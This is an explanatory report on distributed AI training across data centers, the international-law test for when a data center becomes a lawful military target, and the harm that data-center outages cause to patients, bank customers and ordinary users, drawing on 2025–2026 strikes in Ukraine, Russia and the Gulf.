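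If two sites train a model with 100 billion weights together, each has to send 200 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes per weight. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, that takes 200 × 8 ÷ 100 = 16 seconds. If each step also needs 5 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange, they work for only 5 seconds out of every 21, or 24 percent of the time.

A link ten times as fast would shorten the exchange to 1.6 seconds, and the software could send most of the data while the chips are still computing. Companies can therefore train models across distant sites at nearly full speed if they have enough dedicated fiber.

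Some data exchanges between chips have to stay inside a building. Large models are often too big for one chip, so developers divide individual calculations among several chips, which exchange results many times within a single step. An Nvidia H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with nearby chips, and a delay of even a few milliseconds in each exchange would leave it mostly idle.

### Training with less communication

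Distant sites can train a model together without exchanging results after every step. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then combine the changes to their weights and continue from the same new weights.

In the example above, if the chips exchanged results every 500 steps, they would compute for 2,500 seconds and then wait for 16, so they would be working more than 99 percent of the time even over the slower link. Google's researchers cut communication by the same factor without losing quality, but they tested models with at most 400 million weights.

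However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so their combined changes may improve the model less than the same amount of computing would at one site. A 2025 Google study of models with up to 10 billion weights found that this shortfall shrinks as models grow. It would hardly matter for models a hundred times larger if the pattern holds, but the study didn't test models that large.

A version published the same year sends only part of the model at a time, in compressed form, while training continues. This removes the sudden peaks in traffic, so a site can use a much cheaper connection.

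Each site still needs enough chips to hold the whole model. During training, a trillion weights and the associated data take up about 16 terabytes, equal to the memory of 200 H100s. A data center with 200 H100s is small by today's standards, but it would add little to a large training run.

### How large these runs have become

Companies with their own fiber already train leading models across several sites. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes training over multiple data centers. In a test that Nvidia described in 2025, 3,072 GPUs in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart trained a model with 340 billion weights at 96 percent of the speed of a single site. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it was connecting its AI campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training runs.

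In 2025, Epoch AI judged that a company could divide a much larger training run, one using 10 gigawatts, among about two dozen sites. Nobody has built such a network, and it would also depend on long fiber routes, which an enemy can cut without attacking a data center.

Training runs over ordinary internet connections are much smaller. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread over three continents. Chips were busy 96 percent of the time when all the machines were in the United States and 83 percent when they were on different continents. In March 2026 a group called Covenant AI released a model with 72 billion weights. Participants connected over the internet had trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

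A common estimate of the computing in such a run is six calculations per weight per token:

INTELLECT-1: 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22

Covenant's model: 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23

The second run was about eight times as large as the first, but the recent estimate for a leading model, 10^26 calculations, is about 200 times larger than the second run. The internet runs show that the method works with slow connections and scattered owners, but not yet that anyone could train a leading model this way in a reasonable time.

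Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread across sites. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and a central cluster adjusts the weights. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which scattered machines can make independently before sending back short pieces of text. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way.

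Splitting a training run across sites doesn't necessarily make it safer. If every site has to exchange results at each step, losing one stops the rest until engineers reorganize the work. Google DeepMind addressed this in April 2026 with a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips don't wait for one another. The company used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. When the researchers deliberately disabled groups of chips, the others continued, and the missing groups could rejoin later.

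Developers already save the state of a training run regularly because chips and cables often fail. For a model with a trillion weights, the saved state is about 16 terabytes, and a 100-gigabit link can send it to another site in a little over 20 minutes. A strike would then destroy only the chips and the work done since the last copy was sent. If a company had divided a run among six equal sites and lost three, the rest of the training would take about twice as long.

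## When a data center becomes a lawful target

An army that rents commercial computing can spread its work over several sites, as Yandex is now doing with its cloud. Each building the army uses may then become a lawful target, together with the civilian services inside it. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I sets the test, and states outside the protocol accept its definition of a military objective as customary law.

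### The two-part test

A data center is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A data center that fails either condition is a civilian object, and attacking it is unlawful.

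An object qualifies by its nature if it is military by design, such as a tank, regardless of its current use. A data center built into an army headquarters could qualify this way, but the Lieber Institute considers it unlikely that an ordinary data center building, with its cooling and backup power, would. The late Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued that oil is so vital to modern war that oil installations are military objectives by nature. Someone could make the same argument about computing, but most lawyers reject it even for oil, according to *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026), a Lieber Institute essay by Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at West Point.

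The location criterion covers places an army needs to hold or deny to its enemy, such as a mountain pass. A data center would rarely qualify, and being near a military site isn't enough. Stargate UAE, for example, does not become a military objective merely because it is close to Al Dhafra air base.

An object's use is what people are doing with it now, and its purpose is what they intend to do with it later. Almost every case about a commercial data center depends on its use or purpose.

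According to Just Security, the threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low, but authorities differ on how to describe it. Under the US Law of War Manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate, while a study group of the International Law Association wanted a proximate connection between the object and the fighting. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare excludes merely hypothetical contributions.

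The advantage must be military. Schmitt (2026), in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, does not count financial or psychological gains, or the general aim of pushing an enemy to give up. The advantage must also be definite, which the US manual explains as concrete and perceptible, though it may come later.

Backups make it harder to show a definite military advantage. A Just Security article argues that striking one of several data centers that hold the same military data still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one. That is hard to accept if another site takes over within seconds and the army notices nothing. The argument is stronger if the strike removes capacity the army needs, or if the attacker plans to strike the other sites too. Biggerstaff accepts that an advantage can build up over a series of attacks, provided the attacker reasonably expects it to.

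### Four data centers

The table applies the test to four commercial data centers, each with a different connection to an enemy's armed forces.

| Connection to the armed forces | Criterion | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Runs targeting software | Use | Military objective |
| Stores payroll records | Use | Civilian in most cases |
| Trained a military AI model last year | None still applies | Civilian |
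| Will host military work from next month | Purpose | Military objective if the evidence is reliable |

A data center is easiest to classify as a lawful target when it runs targeting software. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped US forces identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A data center that runs such a system contributes to attacks as they happen, and shutting it down could slow them.

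Just Security gives the example of personnel records for park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers. The army employs them, but losing their files would not affect any military operation. Soldiers' payroll records are a less clear case. Troops who go unpaid for months may fight worse, but one late payday has no obvious effect on operations, and an army could probably pay them using backup records.

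On 11 March 2026, a missile hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank. Georgia Tech cites a report that US or Israeli forces apparently fired it. Bank Sepah had absorbed several lenders linked to Iran's armed forces, so it may well handle military pay, but it also serves ordinary customers. If handling military pay was the site's only military connection, the strike would be hard to justify without a very broad view of what contributes to military action.

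A data center that finished training a military model last year no longer contributes to military action. The army can store the model's weights elsewhere, where destroying the building would not affect them. Just Security therefore argues that a data center must have a current or planned military use to be a lawful target. The site would meet that test if the army still used it to retrain the model on new battlefield data. A site that trains only civilian AI is not a military objective merely because another state fears what the technology might become.

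If an army has contracted to start using a data center next month, whether the building is already a lawful target depends partly on how sure an attacker can be of that future use. Biggerstaff relies on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide by international lawyers to the law on cyber operations. Under its test, the available information must be reliable enough for a reasonable attacker to conclude that the object will be converted to military use. Just Security sets a stricter standard, close to certainty. A contract that names the building and a start date, backed by reports of military equipment arriving, would probably meet both standards. A contract that lets the army use any of a provider's twenty sites would not show which site it will use.

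An attacker's earlier strikes can also change how the remaining sites are likely to be used. A US Navy commentary that Biggerstaff quotes gives the example that a civilian runway may become a military objective once the runways at military bases are unusable. Commercial data centers could likewise become more exposed to attack as an army loses its own.

Russia's November decree, which reserves 10 percent of private data center capacity for the state, makes such a move easier. But it does not turn every private data center in Russia into a military objective, because officials could use the space for tax records or hospitals. An attacker would need to know that officials had chosen a particular building for military work. Sberbank's unfinished data center raises a similar problem, because it was not in use when Ukraine hit it in October and only its purpose could have made it a lawful target.

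### When the attacker is unsure

The protocol's presumption of civilian use in cases of doubt is in Article 52(3), and it covers ordinary commercial data centers.

The treaty rule binds Russia and Ukraine, but whether customary law contained a similar presumption for states like Iran was long disputed. Until July 2023, the US Law of War Manual denied that it did. The Defense Department then reversed its position, and the manual now tells commanders to presume an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates it is a military objective. Just Security describes the presumption of civilian status as the prevailing view.

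A commander in war is seldom completely certain, so slight uncertainty doesn't rule out an attack. Just Security treats doubt as a matter of degree. No rule sets the required certainty as a percentage, and it depends partly on the value of the target and on how many civilians would suffer if the information were wrong.

Suppose an attacker knows that an enemy runs its targeting software in one of six data centers around a city, but not which one. If all six are equally likely, each has about a 17 percent chance of being the right one, which is far too low for an attack. Striking all six would destroy the software but also five civilian buildings, so the attacker has to find out more. If intercepted traffic raised the probability for one building to 90 percent, a commander might reasonably act on it, although another might want more evidence if the building also held hospital systems. Even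 good information may be out of date by the time a long-range drone arrives.

### What a military contract proves

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) attributes the growth of military cloud contracts to modern sensors, which produce more data than armed forces can process on their own servers. In its public case against American cloud companies, Iran cited the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the Pentagon's program with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

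Just Security rejects the contractual relationship as a test because a contract of this kind doesn't show which building is used for the work. Its test is whether the building itself is in military service.

American storage rules make the contract even weaker evidence about data centers abroad. Cloud contractors must keep the Defense Department's data in the United States unless it is on the department's own premises or an official authorizes another location. Storing it in Amazon's commercial sites in the UAE or Bahrain would have required such authorization, and there is no public evidence that anyone gave it.

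According to Just Security, if any army used those sites, it was more likely to run AI there than to store data, because delays matter in fast operations. Just Security also cites reports that US forces kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war with Iran, and presumes that this relied on Amazon's data centers. But Amazon has data centers on several continents, so even a confirmed report that the military used them would not show which building was involved.

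Attackers have a stronger legal argument for striking a data center when military and civilian data share hardware. Lawfare warns that a provider may separate the two only by software, such as access controls. An attacker can then argue that the shared machines contribute to military action. That argument is sound if the military work is important and the attacker has identified the right building. On the prevailing view, the whole building then becomes a military objective, though states disagree about how to count its civilian parts. A military customer elsewhere on the provider's network would not be enough to make the building a military objective.

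Israel's use of Microsoft's cloud is much better documented. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's Azure servers in the Netherlands to store intelligence, including intercepted Palestinian phone calls, and to run an OpenAI language model. Microsoft reviewed the press reports, found evidence for parts of them, and cut off the unit's access to some services in the autumn of 2025.

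Those reports linked a particular military unit to a type of work, a provider and a country. The data center that held the stored calls probably met the test while the unit was using them for current operations, but not after the unit left. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the country within days of the first article about it, so an attacker who relied on that article could soon have hit a building that no longer held Israeli intelligence.

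An enemy of Israel would also have had to justify using force on Dutch territory, because the Netherlands was not a party to the war. The building's status as a target was not enough to justify using force there.

### Does paying for a war count?

A data center can help finance a war without doing any military work. It may process a bank's payments or run an oil exporter's sales system. The US Law of War Manual extends "military action" to a country's capacity to sustain a war, and its examples of economic targets include power stations and oil refineries.

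An ICRC commentary reads the phrase more narrowly and excludes objects that merely sustain the economy behind the fighting. Critics of the American view fear that it has no natural limit. Nearly every business in a country at war pays taxes, so an enemy could describe nearly all of them as contributors.

Biggerstaff agrees that revenue alone does not make something a military objective. But he argues that an attacker can sometimes trace money from an object to military operations, and that the law gives export industries no special immunity. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining provide about 90 percent of Russia's defense budget. Biggerstaff reasons that the more an army depends on one source of income, the more likely it is that someone can prove the link to military operations for at least some of the facilities involved.

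He also quotes a former Pentagon general counsel's concession that each additional link in the chain generally makes the military advantage less certain. Money adds to this uncertainty because it is interchangeable. A government that loses a billion dollars in oil revenue can borrow, raise taxes or cut pensions and still buy the same number of shells. The attacker may therefore know that the government has less money, but not whether military spending will fall.

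This dispute affects fewer data centers than it might seem. A site that controls fuel deliveries to an army would also count as a target under the narrow view, since fuel supply is a military use. The two views may differ on an oil exporter's sales system. The food delivery apps that relied on Amazon's cloud in the UAE are too remote from the fighting to count under either view.

Governments that favor the broad view also have to consider how their enemies could use it. The United States has more large cloud companies than any other country, and their data centers support a lot of taxable business.

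### A building, a network or a company

Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, has led lawyers to argue about what an attacker must assess. Starting in mid-July 2026, Ukrainian drones struck more than twenty of the company's warehouses. President Volodymyr Zelensky initially said that the warehouses supplied the Russian military with drone components and navigation equipment. Writing a few days after the first strikes, Schmitt reasoned that if this was true, the warehouses were military objectives. He also insisted that each target needs its own assessment.

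The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026), by the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan, applies that rule to the campaign as a whole. Ukrainian officials later called the strikes "long-range sanctions" and defended them by pointing to what Wildberries sells. Khachatryan responds that sanctions apply to companies but Article 52(2) applies to objects, and two warehouses may have nothing in common except their owner.

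Khachatryan also doubts the original claim. Wildberries is a marketplace where outside sellers offer drone parts and body armor to anyone. A warehouse is in military use when equipment is passing through it on its way to the army, but not merely because it holds electronics that a soldier might buy one day. If such stock made a warehouse a target, every shop that sells similar goods could be attacked too. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence also reported disrupting the company's payments and customer service. Neither has anything to do with drone parts, so Khachatryan takes the operation as further evidence that Ukraine was aiming at the company.

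An attacker may sometimes assess an air defense network's radars, launchers and command posts together because they perform one military task. Evidence from several buildings can also support an inference about another. Khachatryan accepts both points but thinks the evidence would have to be very strong for a company with about 200 major sites. Even if Ukraine had proved military use at 21 warehouses, they would be only about a tenth of the company's major sites. They would not be a random sample either, since Ukraine presumably started with the warehouses it suspected most.

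The data centers in a cloud region are more integrated than the warehouses in a chain. Three availability zones may run the same military program and take over from one another automatically. An attacker with reliable evidence of this could treat all three as military objectives, because each is in military use or ready for it. This reasoning would not apply to a data center of the same provider that runs only civilian work.

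Storage is harder to judge, because the software may split one military file across three zones so that the file survives the loss of any one. Striking a single zone would then gain the attacker very little, so the case for treating it as a military objective would be weak unless the attacker also expected to destroy a second.

Iran made the broadest claim of this kind on 31 March, when it threatened the regional facilities of 18 American companies. According to Georgia Tech, the list included Apple, Intel and HP as well as the large cloud providers. Ownership by one of these companies is not evidence of how a particular building's servers are used.

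### Objections to "dual-use" targeting

Some critics object to the readiness to treat shared infrastructure as a target at all. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, a 2025 Yale Law Journal article by Oona Hathaway, Azmat Khan and Mara Revkin, argues that the growing practice of treating such objects as targets has weakened the protection of civilians. The Kyiv Independent's *Is Wildberries a legitimate military target?* reports that lawyers also warn against reading "military objective" too broadly.

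The criticism fits data centers well, because a large one can have thousands of customers and Article 52(2) sets no minimum share of military use. An army program that occupies 1 percent of the servers can make the building a military objective if the program is important enough. But a rule that protected any building with mostly civilian users would give armies a reason to move their most valuable systems into data centers that serve hospitals and banks.

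SMEX, a digital rights organization in Beirut, warns that the Gulf strikes may have set a dangerous precedent. One possible response is a complete ban on attacking data centers. Additional Protocol I already restricts attacks on dams and nuclear power stations because of the floods or radiation they could release, and it protects drinking water installations because civilians can't survive without them. The protocol has no such rule for data centers, so states would have to agree on one.

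States would probably refuse to protect a data center that runs targeting software. They might be more likely to accept a narrower rule, such as one protecting sites that a government has declared free of military work. But enemies would want to verify the declarations, and inspectors can't tell what a server does by looking at it.

### The reasons Iran, Russia and Ukraine gave

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked Amazon's data centers to find out what role the centers played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish this before the attack, and adds that it is unclear how a drone strike could have revealed it.

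Iran may have meant that it already suspected military use. There is no public evidence that any army used the three buildings Iran damaged in March. If no army used them or was almost certain to, the attacks violated the ban on targeting civilian objects. Iran could have had unpublished intelligence, and Just Security does not reach a final verdict.

The missile strike that Iran claimed on the Bahrain site in July would be even harder to justify. Amazon's region there had been offline for about three months, and the company had long advised customers to leave. The site was very unlikely to be in military use, so Iran would have needed reliable evidence of plans for military use after repairs.

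The same test applies to Iran's enemies. SMEX cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. That link is relevant because the Guards are part of Iran's armed forces, but they also have extensive business interests, so the attackers would still have needed to know what the servers were used for.

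Russia's Defense Ministry gave a better kind of reason for its strikes in Kyiv when it claimed that the data centers processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Any building that did so was probably a military objective. The claim would have to be true of each building hit, and Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers of at least eight companies by 8 October. Ukrainian forces do rely on software to share the positions of enemy troops, but in 2023 the government approved hosting Delta, a major system of this kind, on servers abroad.

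The ministry's joke about "a forced digital detox" does not help its case, because it suggests that depriving civilians of the internet was part of the aim, and that is not a military advantage. A target can still be lawful if the attacker has a second motive.

Ukraine gave less of a military reason than Russia did. *We always respond in kind* (Hyatt, 2026) reports that when reporters asked Zelensky about Yandex on 8 October, he said Ukraine had responded to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers and that he could not share all the details. He did not mention any military use of the site at Sasovo. Ukraine has been more specific about other targets. Biggerstaff quotes its UN ambassador defending a strike on a Moscow refinery on the grounds that it made fuel for Russian tanks and combat aircraft.

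The undisclosed details may include a military use. Ukraine may also have been aiming at the machine-tool factory that shares the Sasovo site. If the factory supplied the arms industry, it could be a military objective, and the data center would then be civilian property damaged in an attack on the factory. That explanation would not apply to Kaluga or Vladimir.

*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines how Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes. According to ANNA News, a Russian outlet that supports the war, Milanovic and Schmitt consider the Ukrainian strikes a possible violation because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had a military use. In its headline, however, the outlet states as fact that Ukraine is breaking international law and does not mention Russia's strikes, which the paper also covers.

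A lack of public evidence does not prove a violation, because armed forces rarely publish their intelligence and Additional Protocol I does not require them to. But the law still required Ukraine to have enough information to judge each site a lawful target when it launched the drones, even if the strikes were retaliation.

### Retaliation and the law on reprisals

If a data center is a military objective, an attacker may strike it out of anger as well as for military gain. Retaliation becomes a legal problem when it is the only justification for the strike.

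A reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of armed conflict but that a state commits to make an enemy stop its own violations. Where customary law still permits reprisals, the ICRC's study lists strict conditions. The enemy must have committed a serious violation, and other ways of stopping it must have failed. The response must be proportionate to that violation, be decided at the highest level of government, and end once the enemy obeys the law again.

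Russia and Ukraine can't use even this narrow exception against civilian objects, because Article 52(1) of the protocol prohibits such reprisals. Britain reserved a limited right to carry out these reprisals when it joined the protocol, but neither Russia nor Ukraine made such a reservation.

The warehouse strikes raised the same issue before the data center strikes did. According to Meduza, a Financial Times reporter cited a senior Ukrainian official as saying that the attacks on Wildberries were retaliation for Russian strikes on the Ukrainian delivery company Nova Poshta. By Nova Poshta's count, Russian attacks hit over 400 of its branches and terminals before 2026. Ruslan Leviev, a co-founder of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war, called both sides' attacks war crimes. That conclusion is too broad if some of the warehouses were supplying an army, but the number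 of Ukrainian buildings Russia hit does not affect whether a Russian building is a lawful target.

Iran has not joined the protocol and could try to rely on customary law, which is less settled. The Intercept (2026) describes Iran's strikes on Amazon as retaliation for the US-Israeli war. But a reprisal must respond to a violation of the rules on how to fight, and starting an unlawful war instead violates the law on the resort to force.

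Iran's first strikes cannot have been a response to the missile that hit Bank Sepah's data center, because they came ten days earlier. If the missile strike was unlawful, Iran could cite it to justify the later attacks in Bahrain as reprisals. But a reprisal must be directed at the state responsible for the violation, and the available reports attribute the missile to the United States or Israel. Amazon is an American company, but its data center was on Bahraini territory and served customers in the region.

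### The people inside

Technicians, guards and cleaners who work for a cloud company remain civilians even if the data center is a military objective. An enemy may not attack them at home or on their way to work. If it plans to strike the building while they are inside, it must count their expected deaths and injuries as civilian harm.

Civilian harm can be considerable at commercial sites. According to Khachatryan, the strikes on Wildberries killed 15 people between mid-July and mid-August, including eight warehouse employees in the first wave. Meduza reported that the strike on Yandex's data center in Sasovo hurt nobody. Data centers need fewer workers than warehouses of the same size, but repair crews can greatly increase the number of people on site after a first attack.

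Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for this. The person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that are protected from attack. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be specifically designed to do so in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. This last condition concerns the purpose of the act, regardless of the person's state of mind.

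A technician who replaces a coolant pump does not meet the second condition, even if the pump cools the servers that run targeting software. Too many other people's decisions come between the repair and an attack. A contractor in the same building who uses the software to select targets for a current operation probably meets all three conditions. Engineers who maintain the software are harder to classify. Routine updates resemble the technician's work, but changing the program during an operation so that it can find a particular convoy is much closer to what the contractor does.

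Soldiers who work in a data center are normally combatants, and an enemy may attack them there or elsewhere. They may sit beside civilians who do similar jobs and wear similar clothes. If an attacker can't tell whether someone is a civilian, it must treat that person as a civilian under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I.

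## How outages harm patients, bank customers and ordinary users

When a data center stops working, the people harmed may live in another country and may never have heard of the company that ran it. Most lose time or money, but losing a service that supports medical care can also put lives at risk.

### From a server hall to a person

The loss of a server hall may not harm users if the provider has a working copy of the service at another site. If it doesn't, users may be able to do the same thing another way, such as paying in cash, until the service returns. Otherwise, the harm depends on what they needed the service for.

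A cyberattack disrupted radiotherapy at Yale New Haven Health, an American hospital group, without causing any physical damage. The group kept treatment plans for its radiotherapy machines on a cloud platform, and staff downloaded a plan each time they treated a patient. When an intruder broke into the platform, the hospitals' access was cut off to stop malicious software from spreading. The machines still worked, but staff couldn't deliver treatments without the plans. Restoring access took more than a week, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper from American medical physicists. Staff gave priority to the patients whom a delay would hurt most. They treated some on machines that could load a plan from a file and sent others to a nearby hospital with a matching machine.

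The table gives typical substitutes for five services and ways they can fail.

| Service | Substitute | Why it may fail | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi app | Another app | It may use the same cloud | A missed journey |
| Payment app | Cash or another bank | The user may keep all their money in one account | Days without money for food |
| Home internet | Mobile data | The same attack may damage both networks | A missed air-raid warning |
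| Glucose alerts | Finger-prick meter | A sleeping patient can't use it | Coma or death |
| Hospital records | Paper charts | Staff may not know a patient's history | Fatal delay or error |

The number of people who lose a service is a poor measure of how serious an outage is, because a company or court can compensate someone for lost sales, at least in principle, but can't reverse a death.

### Banks and payments

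After Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March, customers of at least four large banks in the UAE had trouble with mobile apps and phone banking. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* lists Emirates NBD, Emirates Islamic, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. The banks described the problems as intermittent.

The National could not establish whether the damage at Amazon caused these failures. A link is plausible, because Amazon said the damage had impaired services that financial institutions rely on. But a rush of worried customers in the first days of a war could also overload a bank's app. The newspaper reported no injuries or permanent financial losses from the banking problems.

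The link is much clearer in Russia. After the first strike on Yandex on 8 October, some users of its payment service, Yandex Pay, couldn't reach their money. "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food," one wrote, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex replied that the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. It partly restored the service on 13 October, so some customers may have gone five days or more without access to their money, a serious problem for anyone without a second account.

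An outage can also disable the alternatives people turn to when a service fails. In Meduza's *Alice is still chugging along* (2026), Natasha, a reader in Moscow, describes trying to take a taxi on 11 October. The Yandex app froze while searching for a car, and the rival apps she tried to download seemed to be down too. The driver eventually phoned her, but the app had switched the payment from card to cash, and she had none. She offered a bank transfer, but the driver could only use an account at Yandex's bank, which wasn't working, so she had to find friends nearby with cash.

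Meduza received hundreds of such letters and published the most interesting ones. Its staff checked them for AI-written text but warned that they couldn't rule out manipulation. The letters help explain how failures combine, but they can't show how often this happened.

Meduza reports that the outages also affected the supermarket chain Magnit, the property site CIAN, major banks and news websites. St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport had problems too. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan couldn't order taxis or food through Yandex, and users reported similar trouble in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia. Two Russian government systems, for veterinary checks and for tracking pesticides, went into emergency mode. Most of the harm was inconvenience or lost business, though a long failure of food safety checks could eventually make someone ill.

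### Internet and television in Kyiv

About 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after Russia's attack on 23 September, according to Ukraine's digital ministry. Antoniuk reports that the provider Utels restored service to most of its customers in about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost service on nearly half its network.

Three television channels, Novyny.LIVE, Armia TV and My-Ukraina+, lost their broadcast signal after the strikes on the Cosmonova data center. They kept streaming on YouTube and social media, according to *Удари по дата-центрах Києва* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian site h.ua. Viewers needed an internet connection to watch the streams, and some households had lost theirs that week.

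Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, argued that the internet saves lives because it carries warnings of incoming missiles and drones. Kyiv also has sirens, and many people get alerts on their phones, so people who lose their home connection may still be warned. The available reports do not identify anyone who died because an outage made them miss a warning.

The attacks of 23 September killed two people and injured at least 43, according to Ukrainian authorities, and damaged homes, railway facilities and a market as well as data centers. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports further deaths and seven injuries in an attack on 25 September. Explosions caused these casualties, so it would be a mistake to count them as outage harm. Official counts could also understate outage harm, since someone who missed a warning because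 of an outage and died in a blast would be counted only as a blast victim.

### Glucose monitors

The most dangerous disruption reported after the Yandex strikes affected people with diabetes. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that sends blood sugar readings to a phone app, which sounds an alarm if the level is too high or too low. Very low blood sugar, or severe hypoglycemia, can lead to coma or death.

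On 11 October Sinocare, which makes iCan glucose sensors, warned Russian customers that they might be unable to activate new sensors and that its apps might fail. It told them to keep wearing their current sensors and to check their blood sugar with an ordinary meter. Some users couldn't start the app, according to The Insider's *Diabetes patients in Russia lose access to glucose-monitoring apps* (2026). Nightscout.online, a separate service that lets parents follow a child's readings remotely, had been down since the first strike on 8 October.

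A finger-prick meter is a good substitute for a healthy adult who is awake and has test strips. It is much worse for a child at school or a sleeping patient, because someone has to prick a finger for each reading. The Insider also warns that missing sensor data can stop automated insulin systems, which use that data to adjust the dose.

The Insider reported no injuries or deaths from these failures, but its article appeared four days after the first strike, and a family or hospital treating hypoglycemia might not have connected it with a burning data center. The evidence therefore points to a serious risk but does not document any injury.

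Russia's digital ministry had already put iCan sensors on a list of essential services meant to keep working when the authorities restricted mobile internet. It said that all the glucose monitors on the list processed their data only inside Russia. Keeping the data in the country may have helped during such restrictions, but it also left the service dependent on data centers within reach of Ukrainian drones.

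### Hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure

No study has measured patient outcomes after the 2026 strikes, so the best evidence comes from outages that were not caused by attacks. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Staff had to repair each affected machine by hand.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet addresses every few hours for signs of cyberattacks when the CrowdStrike outage happened. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), they compared the day of the outage with the two weeks before and after, using data on 2,232 hospitals that ran Epic's records software.

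Disruptions were detected at 759 hospitals, or 34 percent of the sample. Interfaces for exchanging patient records went down 128 times across the sample on 19 July, compared with about 6 times a day in the two weeks before the failure.

The team judged that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services, about 22 percent, directly affected patient care, for example by giving doctors access to scans or monitoring a fetus. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. About 58 percent of hospital services recovered within six hours, while 8 percent took more than two days.

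The study counted unresponsive computers and did not measure injuries to patients. A hospital that lost its outside connection may still have had working records inside the building. CrowdStrike also objected that the researchers had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals. A more important weakness for data centers is that the method has difficulty detecting cloud services, which are the ones a strike would interrupt.

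### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until someone pays, usually disrupts hospitals for much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that have to switch to emergency procedures. Most hospitals plan to work on paper for only a few hours or a day, according to *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase* by Paubox, which sells email security.

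*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such disruption kills. It links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people over 65. An earlier draft (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

The researchers looked at people who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because an attacked hospital sends many new patients elsewhere, which could make a simple comparison of death rates before and during the attack misleading. They compared these patients with those who had left in the previous five weeks, and made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked. If the gap between the two groups was wider at the attacked hospitals, the attack was a likely cause.

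The gap was 1.27 percentage points wider, against an average death rate of 3.74 percent, according to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues. That is a relative increase of 34 percent, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. When the researchers used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38 percent.

Without the two largest attacks, the first estimate falls slightly to 1.15 points and becomes less certain. The patients were mostly old, so the same rate may not apply to younger people. The earlier draft found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of those who died in the hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway. Paubox cites an earlier estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

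Losing a data center would probably affect hospitals differently than ransomware does. Ransomware can disable nearly every computer in one hospital, while a strike on a cloud site might remove a single system from dozens of hospitals at once. The effect at each hospital could be smaller.

When ransomware hits a hospital, the number of patients treated there falls by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovers within three weeks, according to a study abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Many of the patients who would have been treated there go to other hospitals. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits to the two departments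 rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Patients waited longer, and more left without seeing a doctor.

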